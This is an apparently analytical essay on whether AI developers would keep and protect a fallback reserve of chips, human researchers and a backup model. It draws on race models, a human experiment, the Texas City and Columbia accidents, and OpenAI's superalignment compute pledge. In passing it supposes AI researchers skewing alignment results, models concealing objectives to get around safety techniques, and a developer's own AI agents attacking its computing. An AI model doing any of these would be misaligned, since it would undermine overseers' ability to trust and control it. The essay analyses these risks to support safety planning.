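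A developer could instead take the compute from what it uses to serve customers. In the companion paper on allocating compute, Gan finds that doing safety research with this compute leaves every capability date unchanged, so the developer loses revenue but doesn't fall behind in the race. A racing developer would prefer this, but a regulator might not, because when a company uses only a small part of its compute to serve customers, taking more of that part can hurt them more than slowing capability research would. According to one frontier developer's accounts, at least 73% of its compute spending goes to uses other than serving paying customers. In Gan's calculation, that share is large enough that taking the compute from capability research would hurt customers less.

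Rivals also can't tell a reserve from ordinary capability research, so holding one doesn't persuade them to slow down. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which a company that convincingly commits to more safety and a slower pace leads its competitors to slow down too. The safer race partly makes up for the cost of the commitment. A developer with a hidden reserve bears the cost without getting this benefit. If rivals did learn of the reserve, they might speed up, since a fallback can let its owner hand more work to AI sooner.

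A race can lead developers to cut the reserve even when they can't see one another's safety levels. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses its safety level without seeing the others', and cuts it because it expects them to cut theirs. A developer could therefore give up its reserve in response to cuts its rivals hadn't made.

Companies that compete for years might do better than teams that choose only once. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can each keep to a safe pace as long as the other does, and race if the other speeds up. When the danger is low, this arrangement fails because each company gains more by racing. When the danger is intermediate, it works only if each company finds out soon enough that the other has sped up, because a longer delay lets a cheater build a bigger lead before its rival responds. In the model,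 a company's newest capabilities stay hidden only until it deploys them. But a missing reserve could stay hidden until an emergency, which might never come, so the threat of retaliation would do little to stop companies from cutting their reserves.

Fudenberg and Koh find that when the danger is high enough, the safe pace can last no matter how long the delay is, because a leader gains from slowing down for a while even if its rival keeps racing. A developer could keep a reserve in secret for a similar reason, but only if it expected to need the reserve and believed it would work.

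## Does competition always reduce safety spending?

The race models of Armstrong and colleagues and of Gan predict that competition makes AI development more dangerous. But developers in those models earn nothing extra when customers like a safer product, and they never respond to a rival's last move. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) argues that the benefits of reliable systems, along with liability and coordination, can change the outcome. Models that include customers or let rivals respond to each other give this some support, as does an experiment with human players.

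### Leaders and laggards

Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited people online for the experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, matched them in pairs and had each person run a company in a technological race. Their main analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs. In every round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe development also earned more points straight away. Two safe players earned 1 point each and two unsafe players earned 2 each, while a lone unsafe player earned 2.4 and left the other with 0.6. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round. When it ended, the player in front won 100 points, worth £2, or the two split the prize if they were level.

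The winner also risked a setback that would wipe out everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of the winner's choices that had been unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Even with a 90% maximum, a little unsafe play was worthwhile. In a nine-round race against someone who always played safe, a player who also always played safe would tie and earn 59 points. Making one unsafe choice would win the race and raise expected earnings to about 99 points, despite a 10% risk of a setback. Making nine unsafe choices would lower expected earnings to about 12 points.

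From the second round on, people chose the unsafe option 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. Domingos and Han had predicted that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, and that their general attitude to risk would affect their choices, but neither prediction held.

The rival's last move mattered much more. A player's odds of choosing unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just played unsafe rather than safe. Someone who would choose unsafe half the time after a safe move would therefore choose it about 70% of the time after an unsafe one.

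The evidence on race position is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Domingos and Han give no separate percentages for leaders and laggards, only an estimate of how a lead changed the odds of choosing unsafe. When both players had just chosen safe, each step of lead lowered those odds by about 26%. A player who would choose unsafe half the time when level would do so about 36% of the time when two steps ahead, and 64% when two steps behind. This estimate is barely statistically significant, and is not significant if the analysis ignores players' first-round choices. In the same analysis, a lead made players who had just chosen unsafe slightly more likely to do so again. A simpler estimate covering all situations finds leaders very slightly more likely to choose unsafe, though that could be chance. The experiment therefore gives only weak support to the idea that a developer with a lead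 will keep a reserve that a laggard would cut.

The game's £2 prize was also tiny compared with the billions of dollars of chips at stake in a developer's decision. Two features of the game matter especially for fallback capacity. Only the winner could suffer a setback, so a player who was sure to lose had no reason to play safe, whereas a real laggard's AI researchers can go wrong just as easily as the leader's. Players also saw each other's choices after every round, but developers can't see whether a rival has a reserve. Players' strong response to a rival's last move is therefore better evidence about public decisions, such as pausing a training run, than about reserves.

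In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven AI models play the same game. Some models that played unsafe about equally often reacted quite differently to their rivals and to being ahead or behind. In races with three to five players, unsafe play did not rise steadily with the number of players. These results are exploratory, and some models could recite the rules but not work out the payoffs. Still, the results suggest that the game's incentives alone don't determine how a player reacts to falling behind. AI company executives might react differently from either group.

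### What customers will pay for

Customers can give a developer a commercial reason to spend more on safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a developer that supplies AI to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies whose chatbots sometimes give bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The agencies bear the cost of these mistakes, so the developer can charge them more for a safer model. Both the developer and the agencies can pay for extra safety training.

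Competition among the agencies raises their own spending on safety. An agency that makes fewer costly mistakes can take sales from the others, so each has a reason to spend more than would maximise the industry's combined profit. Suppose there are ten agencies, their services are halfway between unrelated and interchangeable, and accidents fall in proportion as safety data grows. By Tsoy's formulas, the agencies bring the total to twice the level that would maximise the industry's profit if they do at least some of the training themselves.

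The developer's own spending depends more on how many customers it has, because its training improves the model for all of them at once. If they pay a subscription on top of running costs, and still do some safety training themselves, the developer chooses

$$n = \left(m\,\phi\,\rho\,\frac{\lambda}{\lambda_p}\right)^{1/(1-\rho)}$$

or no extra training if the formula gives less than 1. Here $n$ is the amount of safety data, on a scale where 1 means no extra training, and $m$ is the number of customers. The developer's bargaining power is $\phi$, and $\rho$ measures how well its data carries over to customers' tasks; both lie between 0 and 1. The costs of a unit of data are $\lambda$ for a customer and $\lambda_p$ for the developer.

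With $\rho$ at 0.5, doubling the number of customers quadruples the developer's safety data. But the developer pays the whole cost of its training and gets only part of the benefit through fees. If $\phi$ is also 0.5, it chooses a quarter of the safety data that would maximise the industry's profit.

Fiercer competition among a fixed number of customers doesn't have the same effect. If the agencies' services become more alike, the amount in the formula stays the same, and if the agencies pay by the token instead, the developer spends less on safety. Tsoy also sketches a market with several developers, where competition lowers their fees but doesn't change safety spending, provided customers find it costly to switch. If switching were free, price competition would leave the developers with no profit from serving customers.

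Tsoy deliberately leaves out catastrophic risks and considers smaller errors that more training can reduce. Customers encounter such errors often enough to bargain over them, but the worst consequences of a failed alignment programme would fall largely on people who aren't customers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that companies have less incentive to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. Leading developers have adopted some common safety measures anyway, but the report finds limited evidence that these work over the long term. So even where the market leads companies to spend more on safety, it is hard to tell how much protection the money buys.

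A big enough accident could still hurt a developer's business, whoever the victims were. One comment in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, was that developers would want to avoid an "AI Three Mile Island" (after the 1979 accident at an American nuclear plant) because of the backlash from the public and regulators. Another was that commercial pressure would make companies release models even when they knew serious harm was likely. Both seem plausible. Fear of a backlash should influence a company that expects to be in business for decades more than one that may run out of money next year.

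### When two companies hold each other back

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who then led Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he would also prefer that, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) use this exchange in *Racing to Ruin* to introduce the question of when companies can slow down without such an agreement.

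In their later model, Fudenberg and Koh have two companies choose a speed between 0 and 1 at every moment. Safety research, which benefits both, advances at a fixed speed $g$. Whenever the leading company's capability is ahead of safety, there is a danger of a disaster that would end both companies' profits. A company's profit grows with its own capability at rate $\alpha$ and shrinks with its rival's at rate $\beta$. If the danger $\lambda$ is the same at any distance above the safe level, the possible outcomes are:

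| Danger | Range when $\alpha=2$, $\beta=1$, $g=0.5$ | Can both race? | Can both keep to the safe pace? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\lambda < (1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$ | Below 0.5 | Yes | No |
| Between the two thresholds | 0.5 to 1 | Yes | Yes |
| $\lambda > (1-g)\alpha$ | Above 1 | No | Yes |

The factor $1-g$ is the difference between full speed and the safe pace. When both companies slow down, each gives up growth of only $\alpha-\beta$, because each profits from the other's slower progress. A company that slows down alone gives up the full $\alpha$, so it will slow down only if the danger is greater.

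In one of the paper's worked cases, the danger is equivalent to a constant 0.9, and the companies may end up either both keeping to the safe pace or both racing. If two level companies keep to the safe pace, each can expect future profits worth 0.4 for every unit of its current profit rate, about 16% more than the 0.345 each can expect if both race. But a company with a small lead gets only 0.340 if it slows down until its rival catches up while the rival goes on racing, so neither company gains by slowing down if the other is determined to race.

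Being ahead or behind has a clearer effect here than in the experiment. When the companies follow the safe arrangement, the one behind always races to catch up, and the leader slows down or pauses to let it. But if capability is already far ahead of safety, the leader keeps racing because it would lose too much by waiting.

A company can still cheat by building a lead with models its rival hasn't seen, and this is a bigger problem when the danger is lower. With the danger constant at 0.9, Fudenberg and Koh's formulas imply that the companies can keep to the safe pace unless a secret lead would raise the cheater's profits by more than about 36% compared with having a level rival. At 0.6, a 4.5% gain is enough to break the arrangement. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an outside evaluator such as METR could help by tracking progress inside the companies before they deploy new models.

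Faster detection doesn't always help, however. In *Racing to Ruin*, a company that stops can't start again, and it doesn't know whether its rival is the kind that never stops. Fudenberg and Koh find that if trust is low, both companies race until disaster strikes. With moderate trust, both may stop at once, but somewhat faster detection can prevent this by tempting each company to wait until it sees the other stop. Much faster detection makes stopping at once possible again.

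Neither model includes spending on safety, but the later one suggests another use for a fallback. Suppose the danger is 0.6 and both companies discover that their AI researchers have been skewing alignment results, perhaps because of a shared flaw in training. They stop using AI for safety research but keep using it for capability research, where mistakes are easier to notice. If safety research fell to 47% of its former pace, as in the earlier example of withdrawing AI labour, $g$ would drop from 0.5 to about 0.24 and the lower threshold would rise from 0.5 to about 0.77. The safe pace would be so slow that neither company would keep to it. A fallback that held safety research at 80% of its former pace would be just enough to prevent this. But since both companies benefit from safety research, each might leave the other to pay for the fallback.

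### Would customers pay for a reserve?

Customers can see whether a service is reliable, but not whether its developer keeps chips and researchers in reserve. If the chance of needing the reserve is 2% a year, as in the earlier insurance example, a customer who stays for ten years has an 82% chance of never seeing an emergency that requires it. Until one happened, a developer without a reserve would seem just as reliable and could charge less. The incentive Tsoy describes therefore applies much more to mistakes that customers see every week than to a fallback.

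A parallel AI system has the clearest commercial use, because it could keep the service running if a fault forced the developer to withdraw its main model. The replacement could run on the main model's chips. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $17 billion, or roughly $185 million a day. At that scale, the parallel system in the earlier cost example would cost about $1.3 billion a year, so it would have to save about seven days of revenue a year to pay for itself this way. That is a lot of downtime for a service that businesses rely on. A second model also wouldn't help if a data centre failed, and many subscribers would keep paying through a short interruption.

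Most customers would probably be satisfied with a cheaper backup. The developer's previous model can handle many of their requests, and some customers can switch to a competitor's model for a few days. These backups don't have to be able to do alignment research, and they may share the main model's fault. A developer could therefore have an excellent backup for its customers without having one it could trust to continue its research.

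Reserved chips are more useful when a data centre fails, provided they are at a different site. Less than a third of Anthropic's compute served customers in the first half of 2026, so a reserve of 5% of the total could replace at least 15% of the capacity used for customers, perhaps enough for the most important ones. This gives the developer a reason to keep the chips available, but customers and researchers might need them at the same time. For example, if an attack by the company's own AI agents disabled part of its computing, the fallback team would be asking for chips while the company was losing revenue.

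Getting the next model out on time may be a better commercial reason to keep a fallback. A developer that can no longer trust its alignment results would have to delay its next release or go ahead despite the risk, and customers may leave if the delay lasts for months. A fallback team that can quickly work out which results are sound would shorten the delay, which would help the developer even if customers didn't know the team existed. A developer that would release the model anyway would save no time by having a fallback.

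## How do internal budgets shrink a reserve?

A developer can lose its fallback even without pressure from rivals, because someone has to defend the reserve in every budget. No developer has publicly built a full reserve and then lost it, so we can only infer how that would happen. The best evidence comes from other industries, where accident investigators have documented how organisations ran down precautions they rarely needed.

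### From a full reserve to an empty one

The developer in the cost example keeps $1 billion of chips, 100 researchers and a parallel AI system in reserve. At the budget meeting, whoever defends that reserve can point only to an emergency that probably won't happen this year, while every other team can say what it would do with the resources and when the results would arrive. The sales team can say what customers would pay for the chips. A product manager who wants ten of the researchers can name the release they would speed up. The $640 million for the parallel system could go into training the main one, which would raise test scores within months.

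A reserve is harder to defend after a few quiet years. Chips that have never been called back for an emergency look like ordinary chips, a standby team looks like a team with time to spare, and a second model that has never replaced the first looks like a duplicate. But the quiet years are only weak evidence that the reserve is unnecessary. Suppose managers begin by thinking that the yearly chance of losing trust in the AI researchers is equally likely to be 2% or 0.2%. The chance of ten years without an emergency is 82% if the true figure is 2%, and 98% if it is 0.2%. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on evidence, the managers should still give the 2% figure a 45% chance after those ten years. Their average estimate should fall only from 1.1% to about 1.0%.

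Other projects then start to borrow from the reserve. Chips are the easiest thing to lend, because lending them takes only a change in the scheduling software, and the borrower has a deadline while the reserve has none. If urgent projects borrow a tenth of the reserved chips each quarter and return half of what they borrow, 54% of the reserve is left after three years, although nobody decided to cut it. Researchers who go to help with a late release learn the project and become hard to spare. A parallel system gets delayed rather than lent. Its training slot goes to the main model, and it stays a generation behind.

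Staff also leave, and not replacing them is the least painful way for a manager to save money because nobody loses a job. The people with the best offers elsewhere probably go first. Their departure affects the other parts of the reserve too, which need staff who know how to take control of the chips without the main scheduler and who can keep the second model running on new hardware.

The budget might still list 60 researchers, $540 million of chips and a second AI system. But perhaps only five of those researchers have run an alignment experiment without the main AI in the past year, and nobody has checked whether the second system can follow current research. Spending on a reserve usually falls gradually, but the reserve can become useless within a week if the only engineer who can access the chips in an emergency resigns.

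The chips are likely to go first, because lending them is quick and seems reversible. The parallel system is the part most likely to be cut openly. It costs more per year than the chips and the researchers combined, as long as the reserved chips do other work while they wait, and the developer has to pay for it again with each generation of models. The team will probably shrink most slowly, but it would be the hardest part to rebuild. OpenAI moved a large block of chips between projects within a week in August 2026, whereas training an experienced alignment researcher takes years.

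### Drift towards the limit

The safety researcher Jens Rasmussen gave a general explanation of this kind of decline in *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997). He pictured people at work as moving around in a space with three boundaries. If they cross the first, the organisation fails financially; if they cross the second, the workload becomes more than they will accept; and if they cross the third, the work is no longer safe. Inside the boundaries, people have a lot of freedom and constantly try small variations in how they do the job, which Rasmussen compared to the random motion of gas molecules.

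Two steady pressures tend to direct this motion towards the safety boundary. Managers push for efficiency, which moves the work away from financial failure, and staff look for easier methods, which moves it away from overload. A safety campaign can counter these pressures, but only while it lasts.

Backups can hide the drift because, in a plant with several layers of protection, the failure of one layer has no visible effect while the others still work. How close one group is to an accident therefore depends on which protections other groups have let weaken. Rasmussen's example is the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge, Belgium, in 1987. The people responsible for its design, cargo, passenger numbers and timetable had each made choices that saved time or money, and none of them could see how those choices combined. Rasmussen concluded that layered protections are likely to decay systematically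 wherever cost pressure dominates.

Fallback capacity could have the same problem, though this is an inference from Rasmussen's account. The managers of the chips might lend out half of them, confident that the human team could make do. The team might skip its practice days to meet a deadline, knowing that there is a second AI system. That system's engineers might put off an upgrade because the developer has people and chips to fall back on. Each group would be right that one gap does little harm if everything else works.

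Rasmussen doesn't say how fast organisations drift or how often they pull back in time, and draws heavily on cases that ended in disaster. Two later accidents are a better test because investigators published detailed records of the budgets and warnings that preceded them.

### Texas City

On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, overfilled a tower with flammable liquid, which escaped and exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) describes more than a decade of cuts. Capital spending at the refinery fell by 84% between 1992 and 2000, and maintenance spending fell by 41% during the 1990s. In 1999, after merging with Amoco, the refinery's previous owner, BP told its refineries to cut their cash costs by 25%. Texas City cut its cash costs by 23% in the first year. It saved money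 on maintenance, inspection staff, training courses and fire drills.

The refinery also lost much of its ability to cope with unusual conditions. Its central training department shrank from 28 people to eight, and operators had no simulators for practising emergency responses. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2007) adds that the refinery cut the operators at the unit's control board from two to one, and in 2003 gave the remaining operator a third unit to run. A BP hazard review that year recommended a second operator during start-ups, but BP never added one.

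BP received warnings every year from 2002. One internal study that year raised the possibility of a major accident and called for $235 million more in maintenance spending. Another blamed the refinery's condition on a decade of reduced maintenance. In August 2004 the refinery's process safety manager, who was responsible for preventing fires and explosions, pointed out that this work was easy to ignore because major accidents were rare. At the end of 2004, a year in which Texas City made more than $1 billion in profit, BP's refining executives asked for another 25% cut for 2005. The refinery's manager argued that the cut was too deep and got less than half of it reversed. A safety plan dated eight days before the explosion warned that the site would probably "kill someone in the next 12-18 months".

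Consultants who surveyed the refinery that winter explained that managers kept saving on equipment because minor injuries counted against them straight away, while the consequences of poor maintenance might come later, on "someone else's watch". Bonuses had a similar effect. In 2002 the refinery completed 95% of its process safety tasks on time. BP dropped that measure from the bonus formula in 2003, and by 2004 the figure had fallen to 79%.

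The budget totals were a poor guide to this. Maintenance spending rose by 33% in 2003 and 2004, but much of the increase paid for breakdowns and unplanned shutdowns. The paperwork was also unreliable, because supervisors signed off checks on the tower's instruments that nobody had carried out. On the day of the accident, the tower's backup alarm failed. An AI developer's safety budget could likewise grow because its AI systems were causing more incidents, even as the developer became less able to work without them.

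The U.S. Chemical Safety Board put cost-cutting, failure to invest and pressure for production first among its organisational findings. It also blamed weak oversight by BP's directors, a culture that discouraged people from reporting problems, and the company's reliance on injury rates. BP disputed the role of the cuts, and EHS Today's *CSB* reported that the company's investigation had not named budget decisions as a root cause. The Board has the stronger case, since one of BP's internal studies had made the same connection more than two years before the explosion.

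Texas City fits most of Rasmussen's account, but it raises doubts about his preferred remedy, which was to make the limits of safe operation visible and let people practise working near them. The refinery's staff could see the limit and repeatedly told senior executives about it. BP's executives considered stepping in but held back because injury rates were improving. A developer could make a similar mistake if its executives tracked how often its AI researchers misbehaved but never asked whether anyone could replace them.

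### Columbia

A piece of insulating foam struck the wing of the space shuttle Columbia during its launch in January 2003. The shuttle broke up on its return, killing all seven astronauts. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003), the purchasing power of the shuttle budget had fallen by about 40% over the previous decade, compared with 13% for NASA as a whole. The shuttle workforce, including contractors, shrank from 30,091 people in 1993 to 17,462 in 2002.

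Success helped to justify the cuts. NASA added many layers of inspection after it lost the shuttle Challenger in 1986. In early 1991, less than three years after flights resumed, it set out to save 3% to 5% of the shuttle budget each year, partly because of a perception that it had overreacted. In 1995 a committee led by Christopher Kraft, a veteran of the early space programme, called the shuttle "a mature and reliable system" and recommended less oversight by NASA. By the time Columbia took off on its last flight, NASA had completed 87 missions in a row without losing a shuttle. That record was weaker evidence of safety than it sounds, because even if every flight had a 1% chance of disaster, there would be a 42% chance of 87 safe flights in a row.

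The shuttle also shared a budget with a more urgent project, the International Space Station. In 1994 the White House budget office insisted that NASA pay for the station's cost overruns out of its human space flight budget, where the shuttle was the only other large programme. The investigators' list of changes for the financial years 1997 to 2000 shows about $302 million moving from the shuttle to the station and $2.3 million moving back. NASA had not promised to repay the money, but the transfers show what can happen to a reserve when a late and expensive project draws on the same budget. Later, planned spending on safety upgrades also fell within a year from $1.8 billion over five years to $1.2 billion, mainly because the shuttle's running costs had risen.

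Several people warned NASA. In 1995 José Garcia, a senior engineer at the Kennedy Space Center, wrote to President Clinton to oppose ending a system in which NASA and contractor engineering teams checked each other's work. Garcia conceded that the system was expensive but called it the most important reason for the shuttle's success. This two-team system is the closest thing in either accident to a parallel AI system. NASA's own safety advisory panel warned that the Kraft committee's report showed complacency. The programme's head, Bryan O'Connor, resigned over a plan to move its management away from headquarters, and the director of the Kennedy Space Center later threatened to resign unless NASA reversed staff cuts there.

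An organisation can notice that its reserve has shrunk and try to rebuild it. By early 2000, NASA had accepted that it had cut too many people and had begun hiring again. Three years later, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board still found a safety culture "straining to hold together the vestiges of a once robust" safety programme.

The shuttle investigators were more cautious about the budget than the Texas City investigators. They wrote that there was "no straightforward answer" to whether it had made the shuttle unsafe. A 1994 analysis had called the early cuts a "healthy tightening up", and the investigators found no evidence that moving many contracts to a single company had by itself added technical risk. They gave NASA's culture as much weight as the foam in explaining the accident. But they concluded that the programme "was operating too close to too many margins". The record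 is therefore better evidence that budget cuts reduced the programme's spare capacity than that they caused the accident. The lost capacity is more relevant to a fallback, because a reserve that has lost its people can't help in an emergency, whatever its cause.

The Texas City and Columbia investigations both began after a disaster. Other organisations have presumably made cuts just as deep without an accident, and nobody investigated those cuts as closely. The two cases show how a reserve can disappear, but a developer can't use them to estimate how likely that is.

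### Organisations that kept their spare capacity

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board also looked at three organisations that had maintained expensive safety capacity for decades. The US Navy started its SUBSAFE programme, which guards against flooding in submarines, two months after the submarine Thresher sank in 1963. Naval Reactors, which oversees the Navy's nuclear propulsion, had accumulated more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. The Aerospace Corporation, founded in 1960, employed about 3,200 people and independently checked rockets before the US Air Force launched them. Those rockets failed 2.9% of the time, compared with 14.6% for commercial launches, although differences between the rockets may explain some of the gap.

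All three kept decisions about safety away from the managers responsible for cost and schedule. In the Navy's programmes, a manager who wanted to relax a safety requirement needed permission from a separate technical authority. At NASA, the shuttle manager had to weigh safety against cost and schedule, and requirements were easier to waive. The director of Naval Reactors served for at least eight years, which made it harder to leave the consequences of a cut to a successor.

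Naval Reactors also made a deliberate effort to remember accidents, including those at other organizations. By 2003 it had taught more than 5,000 of its staff about the loss of Challenger. Such training works against the tendency to treat years without accidents as proof of safety. NASA had not used its own disasters to train new engineers in this way.

All of these organisations gave their people regular work instead of having them wait for an emergency. The Aerospace Corporation checked each launch, and after the loss of Thresher the Navy limited how deep a submarine could dive until it had passed an independent review. Because the Navy and the Air Force used this capacity all the time, nobody had to argue every year that it might be needed. Chips on standby and a second model in storage would lack this protection, but a fallback team would have some of it if the team regularly repeated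 the AI researchers' experiments and the developer relied on the results.

One weakness of the comparison is that the government paid for all three organisations, and none of them could lose customers to a faster rival. BP is closer to an AI developer in this respect, but its protection against cuts depended on individual managers. One refinery head refused to carry out the full 25% cut of 1999 because they considered it unsafe after so many earlier cuts. A developer can't count on having someone that courageous in charge of its reserve.

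### Investors and scarce chips

AI developers now face strong versions of the pressures Rasmussen described. Compute is scarce enough that Anthropic has paid a premium for short-term supply. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the company's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion, about six times the $131 billion it has on hand, and expects it to need more. To meet those commitments, Anthropic must keep increasing its revenue or raise more money.

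Investors add to the pressure. Mills (2026) reports in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* that OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing to go public at valuations they can justify only by releasing better and better models. Goldman Sachs expects the industry to spend more than $7 trillion on expanding AI over five years, and the leading developers will have to earn a profit on that investment while cheaper open-weight models compete for their customers. Critics told Mills that these incentives will always outweigh the case for slowing down. Others said that companies could face civil or criminal liability for unsafe products, which gives them a financial reason to be careful.

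None of this reporting is about fallback capacity, so we can only infer that the same pressure would apply to a reserve. Listed companies in the United States publish their results every quarter. At Anthropic's scale, the fallback in the cost example would cost about $1.8 billion a year, or $450 million a quarter. If the company had been paying for one in the third quarter of 2026, its operating loss could have grown from $567 million to about $1 billion. Investors would have seen the larger loss within weeks, but they would have had no comparable figure for the risk the fallback reduced.

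Anthropic's warnings to the same investors nearly amount to a case for a fallback. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes the company as saying that its models "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research", and that misaligned behaviour could undermine that work. The company also warns that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, for instance by concealing their objectives, so it may become less able to measure their alignment. It adds that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident. A company that may lose trust in its AI researchers, notice the problem late and be unable to buy enough insurance has good reasons to keep its own reserve. But the warnings don't commit Anthropic to keeping one.

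Anthropic is better placed than most companies to resist its shareholders. A year of the fallback in the example would cost about 1.4% of the money Anthropic has on hand. As a public benefit corporation, it must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the responsible development of AI. A trust with no financial stake elects most of its directors, so public shareholders couldn't vote out the board for keeping a reserve.

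But the cuts at Texas City came from targets that executives set for their own managers, and needed no shareholder vote. Anthropic's executives have their own strong reason to want the chips. In Mowshowitz's reading, the company's central plan is to have its AI improve itself, and the filing claims that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. Whoever owns the shares, a manager who believes that will find it hard to leave 5% of the compute on call for an emergency.

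## Have developers kept their promises on safety resources?

A public promise might protect a reserve from managers who want its chips. No developer is known to have promised to keep a fallback, so the closest precedent is OpenAI's 2023 promise to set aside a fixed amount of compute for alignment research. OpenAI and Anthropic have also promised to hold back models that they couldn't make safe enough. Those promises have fared better than the compute promise, though Anthropic has withdrawn its most demanding one.

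### The 20% pledge

In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI promised to dedicate 20% of "the compute we've secured to date" over four years to working out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who announced the team and would lead it, aimed to solve the problem in that time.

The 20% applied only to compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so chips it bought later didn't count. Many readers took it to mean a fifth of everything OpenAI had, and the South China Morning Post reported it that way. OpenAI didn't say whether "secured" included chips it had ordered but not received, or how it would spread the compute over the four years. It also didn't reserve the compute for the new team, since it expected many teams to contribute.

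Kahn (2024) reports in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that nobody told the team whether OpenAI's pledge meant 20% each year, 5% each year, or perhaps 1% or 2% for three years and most of the total in the fourth.

On any of these readings, alignment's share of OpenAI's compute would shrink as the company grew. If OpenAI owes a fraction $a_t$ of its 2023 compute in year $t$, and its total compute multiplies by $g$ every year, alignment's share of that year's total is

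$$\frac{a_t}{g^{\,t-1}}$$

OpenAI's spending on compute has recently grown about threefold a year, so the table sets $g$ at 3.

| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | All four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the 2023 compute every year | 20% | 6.7% | 2.2% | 0.7% | 2% |
| 5% every year | 5% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| 1% a year for three years, then 17% | 1% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.5% |

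On the most generous reading of OpenAI's pledge, alignment would get only 2% of the compute the company would use over the four years. If the pledge meant 20% of a single year's compute in total, OpenAI could fulfill it by giving alignment researchers no compute until July 2026 and then all its chips for less than three days.

A promise of 20% of current compute would have grown with the company, but it would also have been far more expensive. OpenAI expected to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, and 20% of that would be $10 billion, ten times the yearly cost of the whole fallback in the earlier example.

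### What the team received

OpenAI reassesses its compute budget every quarter, and researchers can request extra "flex" compute between reviews. About half a dozen people familiar with the Superalignment team told Kahn that the team's budget never came close to 20% and that executives routinely rejected its flex requests. Bob McGrew, then the vice president of research, told the team about the rejections. Others, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. The team still published a study of how a weaker model can control a stronger one. Anthropic gave its AI agents the same problem in 2026. But one source said the compute shortage held back the Superalignment team's more ambitious ideas.

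In April 2026 the New Yorker reported that the team's actual share was 1% to 2%. Its reporters, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, spoke to more than 100 people for their investigation of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, according to Mother Jones (2026). That share would fall far short of either 20% or 5% in the first year. It would still be compatible with a plan to deliver nearly everything in the fourth year, because the wording committed OpenAI to so little.

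Kahn's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI didn't respond to his questions. But Leike wrote publicly after resigning that "sometimes we were struggling for compute". Former staff also had a financial reason to keep quiet, because their leaving agreements allowed OpenAI to take back their shares if they criticised it. The sources disagreed about when the trouble began. Five said access to compute got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever and other directors tried to fire Altman, while another said the team had been short from the start. The sources also said only Sutskever had enough influence to win arguments for the team's compute. A reserve that relies on one senior defender could disappear quickly when that person falls out of favour.

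Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, less than a year after the pledge. OpenAI then disbanded the team and moved its remaining 25 or so members to other work. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to Leike's criticism by saying they favoured rigorous tests of models under development over theoretical work on making future ones safe. That is a defensible view of where safety research does most good, but OpenAI had made the pledge specifically for future systems.

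In July 2024 five US senators asked whether OpenAI would honour the pledge and, if not, what share of its compute went to safety research. Their letter, published by Senator Schatz's office (2024), described the pledge as 20% of OpenAI's computing resources, omitting that it covered only compute secured by 2023. OpenAI replied that it was still upholding its promise to devote at least 20% of its secured compute to AI safety "over a multi-year period", and that the promise had always covered safety work across the company. It gave no figure for the compute safety research had received.

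OpenAI was right that the compute had never belonged to one team. But the original promise was for aligning superintelligence, and the 2023 announcement described work on the safety of current models, such as ChatGPT, as separate. OpenAI's reply extended the promise to all kinds of safety work, which made it much easier to keep. For instance, OpenAI estimates in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that monitoring its models takes roughly 20% as much compute as running them. If monitoring counts as safety and compute has grown threefold a year, OpenAI could deliver the fourth year's share through monitoring, without any alignment experiments, once the monitored work reached about 4% of its compute.

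OpenAI's pledge of 20% of its compute to the Superalignment team is a discouraging precedent for a reserve. The team had a public promise, a co-founder in charge and experiments ready to run, and it still didn't get the chips. A reserve held for an emergency would have a weaker claim. But 20% is a large share, and a developer would find it easier to keep a promise of 5%, especially if it could use the chips for other work in the meantime.

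### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, covered safeguards rather than compute. The company promised not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, which it grouped into levels that became stricter as models became more dangerous. If a model's abilities outpaced the safeguards, Anthropic was supposed to pause.

In February 2026 Anthropic gave up that promise. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separated what the company planned to do whatever its rivals did from a more demanding list of recommendations for the whole industry, which it would not commit to following alone. The policy also introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap of public goals, described as "not hard commitments", and reports on the risks of the company's models every three to six months. It required outside experts to review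 a risk report only if the report covered an AI able to speed up research dramatically and left out important information.

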